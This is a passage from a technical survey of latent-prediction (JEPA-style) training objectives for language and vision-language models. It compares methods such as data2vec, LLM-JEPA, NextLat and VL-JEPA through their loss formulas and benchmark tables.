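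| Training steps | about 21,000 in the main run | 1 million | 400,000 to 1 million |
| Hidden tokens | short spans; 15–20% in the transfer tests | 15%, one at a time | 42% |
| Target | the teacher's final output | average of the top ten layers, normalised | average of the top layers, normalised |
| Loss | squared error | smooth L1 | squared error |
| What makes the prediction | a six-layer transformer | the student itself | a small convolutional decoder |

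Earlier experiments show that some of these differences are not enough on their own to cause the failure. data2vec 2.0 combined squared error with a separate predictor, and it hid more of the text than Dinh and Vo did. Masking spans doesn't explain the failure either, since the first data2vec scored slightly higher with spans of four tokens than with single tokens.

The experiments only partly tested whether more text would help. The transfer experiment used 30 times as many sentences as the main one and still failed. But its ten passes came to 30 million sentences in total, while data2vec trained on 256 million sequences of up to 512 tokens each.

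Using only the teacher's top layer as the target lowered data2vec's GLUE score, but Baevski and colleagues don't report that it caused collapse. Lower layers probably retain more information about which word is at each position, so averaging them into the target would make it harder to simplify the target by giving different words the same representation.

Nobody seems to have tested normalisation on text by adding it to the failing recipe or removing it from the working one. Layer normalisation, which data2vec uses for text, stops the targets from shrinking, and the activations of Dinh and Vo's model shrank steadily during training. But layer normalisation can't stop an encoder from giving tea and coffee the same vector.

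The learning rate may matter most, since data2vec could also collapse when the rate was too high or rose too quickly. data2vec's rate peaked at 0.0002 after 50,000 steps. The main text JEPA run was due to peak at 0.001 and, by its schedule, had reached about 0.0007 when it broke down, already well above data2vec's peak. The transfer run peaked at only 0.0001 but got there in 100 steps, much faster than data2vec. Dinh and Vo tried shorter warm-ups and fixed rates in the main set-up, and the model collapsed sooner. They don't report a run that combined a low peak with a long warm-up.

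Network size is another possible cause. Dinh and Vo's main runs used 24 layers, and neither data2vec paper reports a text model with more than 12. Le, Pelloin and colleagues (2026) applied data2vec 2.0 to French in *Pantagruel*. They found training unstable with a 24-layer text encoder and released only the 12-layer version. Changing data2vec's settings one at a time to match the failing recipe would show which of these differences matters.

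### Adding a loss on the words

Pantagruel is also a cleaner test of what latent prediction misses when it doesn't collapse. Le and colleagues trained one encoder with data2vec 2.0's loss alone, and another with that loss plus a loss for predicting the masked words, which they weighted less as training went on. Both encoders learned from about 876 million tokens of French Wikipedia. For comparison, the table includes CamemBERT, a French encoder trained on Wikipedia only to predict words. CamemBERT has a different tokenizer (the program that splits text into word pieces), so Le and colleagues also trained a latent-only model with that tokenizer.

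| | Latent loss only | Latent loss only, CamemBERT's tokenizer | Latent and word losses | CamemBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the sense of a verb | 29.4 | 31.8 | 43.3 | 49.4 |
| Parsing written French | 93.0 | 94.3 | 94.4 | 95.0 |
| Parsing spoken French | 80.5 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 84.6 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 77.9 | 77.4 | 78.4 | 76.9 |
| Classifying reviews | 87.3 | 86.9 | 88.9 | 86.8 |
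| Finding the answer in a passage | 45.8 | 43.5 | 47.3 | 47.1 |

Latent prediction alone produced a usable text encoder, slightly better than CamemBERT at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Its large weakness is distinguishing verb senses, where it scores 14 points below the mixed model. This is some evidence against the argument that contextualised targets help with words that have several meanings, and it is consistent with the idea that latent prediction blurs words that could replace each other in the same sentence. On parsing, changing the latent-only model's tokenizer gives most of the gain that the word loss gives, so the parsing differences are weaker evidence about the objective.

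For speech, Le and colleagues used the latent loss alone, and their models consistently beat French wav2vec 2.0 models. They attribute the difference between the speech and text results to text having little noise for a latent target to discard.

Boukhari (2026), in *Predict and Reconstruct*, combined the two objectives in English. A shared encoder feeds a predictor that estimates the teacher's vectors for hidden blocks, and a second output that guesses masked words. The total loss is

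$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{latent}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{words}},$$

where the latent loss is one minus the cosine similarity between prediction and target, and the network learns $\lambda$ along with its other weights. This isn't a good way to balance two losses. Gradient descent can lower the total by shifting weight to whichever loss is smaller. The cosine loss can never exceed 2, while the word loss starts at around 10 with a vocabulary of 30,522, so training tends to shift weight away from the words. The weight moved slowly in practice, which may have limited the damage.

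After three training passes over Wikipedia, the frozen mixed encoder and a word-only encoder performed about equally on GLUE tasks. The mixed encoder scored 67.6% on sentiment, compared with 68.7% for the word-only encoder, and 50.8% on whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 51.4%. It did better only on recognising paraphrases, scoring 63.1% compared with 59.8%.

The latent loss spread the representations more evenly over the available directions, an improvement that Boukhari argues accuracy misses. On the standard measure of evenness, where zero means all representations are identical and lower is better, the mixed encoder scored −0.16 on the sentiment data and the word-only encoder −0.05. Those scores correspond to typical cosine similarities of roughly 0.96 and 0.99, so both encoders still pointed nearly all sentences in almost the same direction.

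A further test used classifiers trained to recover information about particular words from the sentence vectors. The mixed encoder scored 5 to 9 points lower than the word-only one on this test, and about the same on classifiers for meaning. Boukhari counts this as a better balance between meaning and surface form. But the balance improved only because word information fell, which would also happen if the encoder merged similar words.

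*BERT-JEPA* (2026) applies the latent loss to whole sentences and keeps BERT's loss for the masked words. The latent loss pulls together the summary vectors of sentences that mean the same thing in different languages and pushes apart those of unrelated ones. It avoids the tea-or-coffee problem because it compares complete sentences, so the encoder doesn't have to guess a missing word.

### Predicting several outcomes instead of one

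A predictor could also keep the alternatives separate by outputting a distribution over representations. In November 2026, Giakoumoglou and colleagues did this for images with S-JEPA, their variant of I-JEPA with a random $z$. Its predictor receives the positions of the hidden patches and 128 random numbers that stand for the patches' content.

During training, one small network $q$ receives the representations of both the visible part, $s_x$, and the hidden part, $s_y$. It outputs a bell curve from which the method draws $z$. A second network, $p$, has to produce a similar curve from the visible part alone. The loss is

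$$\|s_y - g(s_x, z)\|^2 + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid s_x, s_y)\,\|\,p(z \mid s_x)\big),$$

where the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $q$'s curve is from $p$'s. It penalises $z$ for carrying information that the visible part doesn't supply. After training, $p$ provides $z$, and each new draw can give a different prediction.

In the tea-or-coffee example, $z$ could specify which word to output, cutting the squared error from 0.5 to zero. Distinguishing two equally likely options takes $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, so the penalty is at least $0.69\beta$. Separating the two words fully therefore gives a lower loss than ignoring $z$ only if $\beta$ is below about 0.7. But if $\beta$ is too small, the predictor can read the answer from $z$, which is the danger LeCun described.

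On ImageNet, S-JEPA scored slightly higher than I-JEPA, with 73.5% against 72.9% on the linear probe with a ViT-Base, and 70.8% against 69.4% with 1% of the labels and a ViT-Large. Each score comes from one training run. Results on other datasets varied more. With a ViT-Large, accuracy rose from 85.6% to 89.4% on counting objects but fell from 48.4% to 44.3% on identifying species. The counting gain is consistent with $z$ letting the encoder keep hard-to-predict facts, such as whether a hidden block contains another cube.

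The predictions vary more where the image is ambiguous. When Giakoumoglou and colleagues turned several draws into pictures, the pictures differed about four times as much over ambiguous regions as over sky or grass. But the variation is only weakly correlated with the predictor's error, with a rank correlation of 0.33 across all patches and 0.16 within a single image.

They tested only images. Text would be harder for this design because one $z$ has to represent the whole input. A sentence with ten hidden words and eight options for each has about a billion possible completions, so $z$ would have to carry about 21 nats to pick one out. The figure would be lower in practice because nearby words constrain each other.

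Other methods make the predictor output a distribution. *VJEPA* (2026), which is unrelated to Meta's V-JEPA, replaces the predicted vector with a learned distribution over vectors. A single bell curve can express uncertainty, but for tea and coffee its centre would still be (0.5, 0.5). *MDN-VJEPA* (2026) uses a mixture of several bell curves, each with its own weight, centre and spread, so one can be centred on tea and another on coffee. The technique comes from older work on mixture density networks, and *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) builds on the same work. MDN-VJEPA describes the method for predicting future states, but the same predictor would work for masked blocks.

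Predicting a mixture solves the averaging problem but leaves the incentive to merge targets. When the targets for tea and coffee are separate, the loss still includes $\ln 2$ because the predictor doesn't know which one comes next, and merging them removes that term. If the predictor also learns the spread of its mixture components, the loss can keep falling without limit as the targets shrink to a point. MDN-VJEPA and S-JEPA therefore both keep a moving-average teacher, the safeguard that failed in Dinh and Vo's text runs.

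An explicit constraint such as SIGReg would rule out the merged solution, but it limits only the overall distribution of representations. An encoder could satisfy it perfectly by adding random noise unrelated to the context. Dinh and Vo predict that a text JEPA with SIGReg would keep a healthy rank and still score well below BERT, but they haven't tested this.

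## Latent losses beside next-token prediction, 2025–2026

Dinh and Vo trained a text JEPA with only a latent loss, and its representations collapsed. Other researchers have kept next-token prediction, the standard way to train a language model, and added a latent loss to it. The next-token loss guards against total collapse, because a network that represents every text identically can only guess words by how common they are. It is still unclear whether the latent loss improves a model that already learns from the words. It has helped a lot on planning puzzles and when fine-tuning weak models on small datasets. On ordinary text, the gains have been small or zero, in tests that have so far only covered models of up to about 1.5 billion weights.

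### LLM-JEPA: matching a description with its code

Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2025), in *LLM-JEPA*, added a latent loss to fine-tuning on data that comes in pairs. A typical pair is an English description of a text pattern and the regular expression, a compact piece of code, that matches the pattern. They treat the two as views of the same content and train with

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} + \lambda\, d\big(\mathrm{Pred}(\mathrm{Enc}(\text{description})),\ \mathrm{Enc}(\text{code})\big),$$

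where $d$ is one minus the cosine similarity.

The language model is both the encoder and the predictor. It represents a text by the last-layer vector at the text's final token. An attention mask keeps the description and the code from attending to each other, since a code vector that included information from the description would be easy to predict. To predict the code's vector, Huang and colleagues append $k$ special tokens to the description and use the vector at the last one. With $k=0$, the description's own vector is the prediction.

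LLM-JEPA has no slowly updated teacher network, and it needs the next-token loss. Without that loss, the fine-tuned model gave only empty answers. The two losses also have different effects, since fine-tuning with the next-token loss alone left the distance between the paired vectors unchanged.

The scores below are averages of five runs. Huang and colleagues presented the work at the ICLR conference in 2026.

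| Model | Task | Next-token loss only | With the latent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion weights | regular expressions | 57.3% | 71.5% |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | regular expressions | 74.6% | 77.2% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | regular expressions | 35.8% | 63.6% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | regular expressions | 33.7% | 43.1% |
| OpenELM, 1.1 billion | regular expressions | 12.1% | 25.4% |
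| OLMo 2, 1 billion | regular expressions | 87.1% | 87.5% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | regular expressions | 87.3% | 87.8% |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | school maths problems | 32.4% | 36.4% |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | database queries | 47.5% | 50.6% |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | factual questions | 20.1% | 21.6% |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | choosing a text's continuation | 69.4% | 70.5% |

The latent loss helps most where ordinary fine-tuning does badly. With the two OLMo models, which already score 87%, it adds less than half a point. The largest gain, on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, is also the least certain, because its five runs had a standard deviation of 17 points. The comparison also slightly favours LLM-JEPA, because Huang and colleagues chose the best of four learning rates for ordinary fine-tuning, then kept that rate and reported the best of 20 combinations of $k$ and $\lambda$ for their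 method.

Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of latent loss. Replacing cosine distance with Euclidean distance cut accuracy on regular expressions from 71.5% to 2.2%. A contrastive loss gave 34.4%, well below ordinary fine-tuning.

The latent loss doubles the compute for training because it needs a second pass through the network. Applying it to a random quarter of the batches, with a larger loss weight $\lambda$ to compensate, avoids most of that increase and gave better results for the same compute.

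The researchers also tried the loss in small-scale pre-training. They trained a Llama with one billion weights from scratch on groups of five paraphrases, having it predict the representation of each paraphrase from the one before, and then fine-tuned it without the latent loss to classify reviews. Pre-training with the latent loss raised accuracy from 56.6% to 57.8% on film reviews with two possible labels and from 26.5% to 27.2% on reviews with five. The models trained with and without it were both barely better than guessing, so the results are weak evidence about normal pre-training.

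LLM-JEPA needs text that comes in pairs, and most text doesn't. *Semantic Tube Prediction*, by Huang, LeCun and Balestriero, proposed a latent loss for language models based on the assumption that a text's representations move in a nearly straight line over short stretches. According to *Semantic Step Prediction* (2026), the aim was to remove the need for pairs.

### What the replay experiments found

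In *ER-JEPA*, Pu, Fan and Lian (2026) examined where LLM-JEPA still fails. They fine-tuned the one-billion-parameter Llama on the regular-expression task and tracked its answers to 2,000 test questions during training. The latent loss levelled off and the vectors for question and answer became almost identical, but many answers were still wrong. About 9% of the answers that were right at one checkpoint were wrong at the next.

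The proposed remedy, ER-JEPA, stores past training pairs in a memory. At every step it picks a few and applies both of LLM-JEPA's losses to them again, using the current network. With the same total compute, ordinary fine-tuning reached 53.63%, LLM-JEPA 68.75% and ER-JEPA 83.65%.

The experiment confirms LLM-JEPA's gain over ordinary fine-tuning, but its controls make that gain harder to interpret. Applying the extra losses to the current batch instead of stored examples gave 81.2%, recovering more than 12 of the 15 points that ER-JEPA gained. Counting the same batch twice adds no new information, so optimisation details seem to affect this score about as much as the latent loss does. Another control gave LLM-JEPA as many training tokens as ER-JEPA and scored 62%, with a standard deviation of 21 points across five runs.

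Ordinary fine-tuning got about 930 of the 2,000 questions wrong, and about 720 of those wrong answers were longer than the correct ones. LLM-JEPA corrected 53% of these overlong answers but only 21% of the answers that had the right length and the wrong content, so it seems mainly to have taught the model when to stop. This would explain why Huang and colleagues found similar next-token losses with and without the latent loss, since an average over all the tokens can hide one bad decision at the end. The 8-billion-weight Llama that gained 28 points had the same trouble ending its expressions.

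Pu and colleagues don't report a run with replay but no latent loss. Varying the latent loss's weight fourfold changed ER-JEPA's accuracy by only about a point, so replay might work nearly as well without that loss.

### NextLat: predicting the model's next state

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) introduced NextLat, a method developed at Microsoft Research, in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*. Its latent target is the language model's own next state, so it needs no paired data.

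Let $h_t$ be the model's last-layer vector after it has read $t$ tokens. A small extra network $p_\psi$, called the dynamics model, receives $h_t$ and the actual next token $x_{t+1}$, and estimates the following vector: $\hat h_{t+1} = p_\psi(h_t, x_{t+1})$. The total loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} + \lambda_h\,\mathrm{SmoothL1}\big(\mathrm{sg}[h_{t+1}],\, \hat h_{t+1}\big) + \lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid \mathrm{sg}[h_{t+1}])\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid\hat h_{t+1})\big).$$

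The second part uses the smooth L1 loss from data2vec, with a stop-gradient (sg) on the target. The third part penalises the difference between the next-token probabilities computed from the real and estimated vectors. To train $d$ steps ahead, the dynamics model takes its own estimate and the next real token as input for the next step, and the two latent losses are averages over the steps. After training, the dynamics model can be thrown away.

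The dynamics model receives the actual next token, so it doesn't have to average "tea" and "coffee" as Dinh and Vo's predictor did. The state after "tea" depends only on the words so far, so a good enough predictor could in principle predict it exactly.

A transformer has no need to keep a running summary of a text, because attention can look up any earlier word when it becomes relevant. NextLat's dynamics model can't look anything up. If a story mentions early on that the key is under the mat, $h_t$ has to carry that fact forward, or the dynamics model can't work out later states that depend on it. Teoh and colleagues prove that if both the next-token and the next-state predictions are perfect, $h_t$ is a *belief state*, meaning that for every bounded function $f$ of the rest of the text,

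$$\mathbb{E}[f(x_{t+1:T})\mid h_t] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_{t+1:T})\mid x_{1:t}].$$

For predicting future tokens, $h_t$ is then as useful as the entire text so far. The output layer turns $h_t$ into probabilities for the next token, and the dynamics model turns $h_t$ and that token into $h_{t+1}$. Repeating these two steps generates all later tokens from $h_t$ alone. The proof requires training only one step ahead.

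The theorem describes an ideal case. On real text, a network can only approximate a belief state, because a vector of fixed length can't hold everything that might matter later in a long document.

### Planning puzzles and ordinary text

Teoh and colleagues trained models on 91 million taxi routes through Manhattan, written as lists of turns. A model trained only on next-token prediction always proposed a legal turn, but only 85% of its routes stayed valid when the researchers forced random detours. Adding NextLat raised that share to 95% and reduced the effective rank of the model's vectors from 160 to 53. The lower rank seems to reflect a better summary rather than collapse, because the model has only 4,580 intersections to represent.

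In the Countdown puzzle, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 90, 8, 20 and 50 make 24 as (90 × 8) ÷ (50 − 20). A bad first step becomes apparent only at the end. Teoh and colleagues compared NextLat with multi-token prediction, which adds output layers that predict several future tokens from the current vector. A model trained with next-token prediction alone solved 33.1% of the puzzles.

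| Trained to look ahead by | 1 step | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-token prediction | 39.2% | 49.7% | 57.3% |
| NextLat | 54.8% | 57.6% | 58.7% |

NextLat's advantage on this puzzle is large at short horizons and nearly disappears at eight steps, so much of the gain comes from looking ahead, and the latent target mainly reduces how far ahead the model must look. On another puzzle, which requires choosing the one branch of a graph that leads to a goal, NextLat solved nearly every case at all three sizes tested, while multi-token prediction did not.

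The results on ordinary text are much closer. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. In the LAMBADA test, a model predicts the last word of a passage, which depends on the wider context.

| | Next-token only | Multi-token, 2 steps | NextLat, 2 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
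| Perplexity on web text | 10.52 | 11.00 | 10.88 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia | 17.93 | 18.61 | 18.44 |
| Perplexity on LAMBADA | 20.26 | 18.34 | 17.83 |
| Average accuracy on eight tests | 58.82% | 58.69% | 59.21% |

NextLat raised average accuracy by 0.4 points, scoring higher on five tests and lower on three. It also predicted web text and Wikipedia slightly worse than the ordinary model. When trained to predict only one step ahead, which is all the theorem requires, it scored 58.79%, no better than next-token prediction. Teoh and colleagues call the improvement modest and suggest that larger gains may require larger models.

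The clearest practical benefit is faster text generation. In speculative decoding, a faster model drafts several tokens and the full model checks them in one pass, keeping the draft up to the first token it rejects. NextLat's dynamics model can draft tokens by repeatedly predicting from its own estimates. This made the 1.3-billion-parameter model up to 3.3 times faster, including 3.2 times on Wikipedia text and 2.4 times on code. Multi-token prediction trained two steps ahead gave a speedup of 1.7 to 1.8 times, because it can draft only as many tokens as it has extra output layers. The speedup from NextLat doesn't depend on it improving the language model.

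Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026), in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, independently tested NextLat on much smaller models, with about 136 million weights and 10 million words of training text. Adding NextLat had a smaller effect than changing the attention mechanism, but the effect was statistically significant. Models trained with NextLat predicted human reading behaviour better and, after fine-tuning, scored higher on five of seven language-understanding tasks.

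### Future tokens or future representations?

Multi-token prediction is the natural alternative to these latent losses, and companies have already used it in large models. DeepSeek-V3 was the first frontier model pre-trained with it, although it predicted only one extra token. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) notes that multi-token prediction does little for smaller models, and *LightMTP* (Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that it harms models with fewer than about 3 billion weights.

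Czinczoll and colleagues compared the two kinds of target in models with 1.4 to 1.5 billion weights. In their method, LightMTP, a small network takes the last-layer vector at one position and predicts the vectors that layer 16 of the same model will compute at the next few positions. Unlike NextLat, LightMTP doesn't receive the tokens in between, so it has to average over possible continuations. The representations didn't collapse, presumably because the next-token loss kept them distinct.

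CORE is a collection of 22 language tests. In the Countdown column, the target numbers are new, and every method except next-token prediction looks eight tokens ahead.

| Method | Extra target | CORE average | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | none | 40.4% | 46.4% |
| Multi-token prediction, Meta's linear version | future tokens | 39.9% | 58.9% |
| Multi-token prediction, DeepSeek's version | future tokens | 35.8% | 55.1% |
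| LightMTP | the model's own future vectors | 40.3% | 56.1% |

Token and latent targets both help with planning, with token targets doing slightly better in one version and slightly worse in the other. The advantage of latent targets at this model size is in ordinary language tasks, where token targets lower the score and LightMTP's vectors leave it about the same. The DeepSeek-style result may be partly due to the small model, and it varied a lot between runs.

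A penalty that pushed apart the vectors at different positions improved LightMTP's predictions of future tokens but worsened its perplexity on ordinary text. So spreading out the representations doesn't always help when the next-token loss already prevents collapse.

### Looking ahead in latent space with tokens as targets

In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) show that a model can compute with representations without using them as training targets. In their method, latent lookahead, developed at Apple, the model feeds its own last-layer vector back in at chosen points as if it were the next token, and repeats this for $\tau$ steps before it writes another token. The loss trains the $j$-th latent step to predict the actual token $j$ places ahead.

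The latent steps can all attend to each other, so what the model computes about a later token can change its choice of the first one. In a small Sudoku, for example, the first empty cell might allow 1 or 3. If a later cell in the same row can only be 3, the first must be 1, but a model that writes one token at a time must fill the first cell before reaching the later one.

| | Next-token prediction | Extra pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
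|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, 4 × 4 | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| Sudoku, 9 × 9 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| Logic questions (ProsQA) | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| Mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

The pause tokens give the model extra computing steps without targets. Latent lookahead beats them on all four tasks, though only slightly on mazes, so training on future tokens matters as well as the extra computation. All four tasks are puzzles, and the method slows the model wherever it looks ahead.

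### Next-token prediction as a JEPA

In October 2026, Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, argued that next-token prediction is already a kind of JEPA. Its two views are the beginning of a document and the continuation. A language model's output layer stores a vector $u_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and the loss for one token $x$ splits into two terms:

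$$-\log p(x\mid h_t) = -\,u_x\cdot h_t \;+\; \log\sum_{v}\exp(u_v\cdot h_t).$$

The first term pulls the representation of the preceding text towards the vector of the actual next token. The second, the log-partition, pushes it away from the vectors of all tokens, which prevents collapse. If every token had the same vector, the loss for a vocabulary of 50,000 would be $\ln 50{,}000 \approx 10.8$, the same as for uniform guessing.

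Balestriero and LeCun call the two halves of a document "bad views". The halves share the author's wording and style as well as the subject, so the network uses part of its representation to encode wording. Captions written by different people for the same photograph are "good views" because they share only the scene.

One test compared text encoders with the image encoder DINOv2 by counting how many of a caption's ten nearest neighbours in the text encoder matched its image's ten nearest neighbours in DINOv2. A text JEPA with 109 million weights, trained on pairs of good views from the texts of 940 million web images, shared 1.8 neighbours out of ten on average. Qwen2.5, a language model with 72 billion weights, shared 1.5. On the same texts, the JEPA needed 21.6 million training samples to match the agreement that next-token prediction reached with 900 million.

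This is strong evidence about agreement with images, but it doesn't show that good views would improve language models. Balestriero and LeCun say that wording is a distraction only for alignment between kinds of data. A language model has to choose words, so it needs information that the theory treats as waste. The comparison also relies on the same broad definition of a JEPA as LeJEPA, and the log-partition makes next-token prediction closer to contrastive learning than to I-JEPA.

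### What a low latent loss guarantees

*Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, 2026) proves that, although next-token prediction and latent prediction are closely related, doing well at one doesn't imply doing well at the other without further conditions. The paper separates three errors: the error in predicting the next token, the error in predicting the next state from the true current state, and the error after the model has run for $H$ steps on its own predicted states.

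Hong's positive result assumes that the probabilities of the next token depend on the past only through $k$ numbers, none of them redundant. A state holding those $k$ numbers is enough to predict the next token as well as any model could. If the numbers also change linearly from step to step, apart from unpredictable noise, training on the latent loss alone recovers that linear rule. This training can recover the numbers only up to an invertible change of coordinates, but the output layer can undo any such change. So rescaling or rotating the representations to look more like a standard Gaussian doesn't by itself change how well the model can predict the next token.

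A model trained only on a latent loss can collapse, so that its state never changes. On a text that alternates "tick" and "tock" forever, a collapsed model has a latent loss of zero but can at best give each word a probability of one half. Its token loss is then $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, while a model that remembered the last word could reach zero. This fits the empty answers that Huang and colleagues got without the next-token loss.

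Conversely, a model can predict every token as well as possible while a part of its state that the output layer ignores drifts at random. If the drift adds a squared error of 1 at each step, the total after eight steps is 8. If the state also shrinks by a tenth at each step, so that old errors fade, even an optimal one-step predictor has a squared error of about 4.3 after eight steps. A good next-token score is therefore weak evidence of how far a model can safely run on its own predicted states.

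*Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models* (Shi, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of growth in NextLat. When NextLat drafted code, its first token matched the full model's choice 92% of the time and its eighth token 23% of the time. The paper's method, HiLP, also summarises the last few states in one vector and directly predicts that summary several tokens ahead, as the upper level of LeCun's hierarchy would. This raised the match rate at the eighth token to 34%.

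Shi and colleagues also tested programming ability, using models with one billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens. On HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, the model trained with next-token prediction solved 8.8%, the one with multi-token prediction 9.2%, the one with NextLat 10.6% and the one with HiLP 11.3%. The two models with latent losses scored highest, but all four failed about nine in ten problems, and the results don't include a measure of variation between training runs.

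The largest model that any of these groups pre-trained with a latent loss has 1.5 billion weights. For larger models, Teoh and colleagues plan a more powerful dynamics model that can attend to the last few states. Letting it attend to the whole past would remove the pressure to summarise that the method is meant to create. They don't know whether training several steps ahead, or comparing token probabilities, will still help at that scale.

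## Predicting text embeddings instead of tokens, and the dispute over capability, 2024–2026

LLM-JEPA and NextLat add a latent loss to a language model that still generates one token at a time. Other groups have trained models whose main output is an embedding of text, which a separate decoder turns into words. Such a model can predict an embedding that covers several words in one step, or delay decoding until someone needs the text. This approach has worked well for describing video. For generating text, it has saved computation, but ordinary token models still produce better text in most direct comparisons.

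### VL-JEPA: answering with a vector

*VL-JEPA* (Chen, Shukor and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-part system from Meta, first released in December 2025, that answers questions about images and videos.

1. A frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder with about 300 million weights turns the image or video into vectors.
2. A predictor, made from the last eight layers of a Llama language model, takes those vectors and the question and outputs one vector of 1,536 numbers.
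3. A text encoder turns the correct answer into a vector of the same length, which is the target. It starts as EmbeddingGemma, an existing encoder with 300 million weights, and keeps learning slowly during training.
4. A text decoder turns the predicted vector into words. The main training doesn't use it.

The loss is contrastive. For a batch of $B$ examples, let $p_i$ be the predicted vector and $s_i$ the target vector for example $i$, both scaled to length one. With a temperature $\tau$, the standard form of the loss (InfoNCE, in both directions) is

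$$-\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i}\left[\log\frac{e^{p_i\cdot s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{p_i\cdot s_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{p_i\cdot s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{p_j\cdot s_i/\tau}}\right].$$

The first fraction is close to 1 when a prediction is much nearer to its own answer than to the other answers in the batch, and the second is close to 1 when an answer is much nearer to its own prediction than to the other predictions. If the encoder gave every answer the same vector, both fractions would be $1/B$, no better than guessing, so the loss prevents collapse without a slow teacher. VL-JEPA is therefore closer to contrastive learning than to I-JEPA, and it does no masking.

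Chen and colleagues froze the text encoder when they tried other losses, because only the contrastive loss prevents collapse. Average accuracy on eight video classification tests was 23.3% with the contrastive loss, 16.5% with cosine distance and 13.5% with Euclidean distance. On question answering, cosine distance did slightly better than the contrastive loss (46.6% against 44.3%).

The argument for predicting embeddings is that a correct answer can be worded in many ways. Asked what happens if someone flips a light switch down, a person might say that the lamp turns off or that the room goes dark. These answers may share almost no tokens, and a token model has to learn to assign probability to both. A good text encoder places them close together, so the predictor has a single target region. This works when the correct answers mean the same thing. If their meanings differ, as with "tea"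 and "coffee" in Dinh and Vo's argument, a single vector still has to represent both.

### The comparison with token training

To compare embeddings with tokens as targets, Chen and colleagues trained one model of each kind on the same captioned images and videos, with the same frozen vision encoder, batch size and number of training steps. For the token model, they fine-tuned a Llama with one billion weights. For the embedding model, they trained a predictor half that size, with targets that apparently came from SONAR, an earlier sentence encoder from Meta. They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a generated caption matches captions written by people, and counted a classification as correct if the right label was among the model's top five guesses.

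| | Captions (CIDEr), 0.5 million examples | Captions, 15 million | Classification, 0.5 million | Classification, 15 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting tokens | 1.35 | 7.1 | 14.0% | 27.2% |
| Predicting embeddings | 1.23 | 14.8 | 14.9% | 41.0% |

The two models start with equal caption scores, and after 15 million examples the embedding model's score is twice as high. This is the strongest result in favour of embedding targets for text, but it covers only the beginning of training. The first stage of VL-JEPA's main run used two billion examples. The embedding model's score barely rose between five million examples (14.7) and 15 million (14.8), so the token model might have caught up in a longer run. The count of trainable weights also excludes the decoder that the embedding model needs to write captions.

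The two models take about the same time when both have to write text, but VL-JEPA saves time when it doesn't have to. A pair of smart glasses, for example, could keep predicting vectors from its camera and decode one only when the vectors change a lot, which would mean that something new is happening. Chen and colleagues tested this on 218 videos of people doing practical tasks, each about six minutes long with about 143 labelled actions. Decoding once a second takes about 360 decodings per video. Using the vectors to choose when to decode gave equally good descriptions with about 126 decodings, a 2.85-fold reduction. However, the test grouped the vectors of a finished video, while a live system must decide before it knows what comes next.

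After further training on 25 million questions and answers, VL-JEPA roughly matched older token models. The comparison below shows the best token-model score that Chen and colleagues list for each test.

| Test | VL-JEPA, 1.6 billion weights | Best token model listed |
|---|---|---|
| GQA (reasoning about a scene) | 61.5% | 66.6% (InternVL-Chat, 13 billion) |
| TallyQA (counting) | 69.9% | 76.8% (PaliGemma, 3 billion) |
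| POPE (is an object really there?) | 85.7% | 87.5% (SmolVLM, 2 billion) |
| POPEv2 (the same, newer) | 86.3% | 91.3% (Qwen2-VL, 2 billion) |

VL-JEPA beat some much larger models, including a 7-billion-parameter Qwen-VL on GQA. But a 500-million-parameter SmolVLM matched VL-JEPA on POPE, so VL-JEPA's small size isn't a clear advantage. VL-JEPA also picked its answers from a list of candidates instead of writing them, and Chen and colleagues tested perception rather than knowledge or reasoning.

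VL-JEPA averaged 52.5% on eight tests of classifying videos without task-specific training, against 44.7% for the Perception Encoder, the best of the encoders trained to match images and text. The gain came from tests of motion and of steps in a task. On Kinetics-400, which depends more on appearance, VL-JEPA scored 64.8%, while the Perception Encoder, which was trained on about 26 times as many examples, scored 76.4%.

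### Large Concept Models: one vector per sentence

A year before VL-JEPA, Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues (2024), also at Meta, applied the idea to text in *Large Concept Models*, with a model that predicts the next sentence instead of the next token. A program splits the text into sentences, and SONAR's encoder turns each one into a vector of 1,024 numbers. A transformer predicts the next vector from the previous ones, and SONAR's decoder turns it into a sentence. SONAR stays frozen, so the targets can't collapse. Barrault and colleagues compare the approach to LeCun's JEPA, except that a JEPA learns its representation space and their model uses an existing one.

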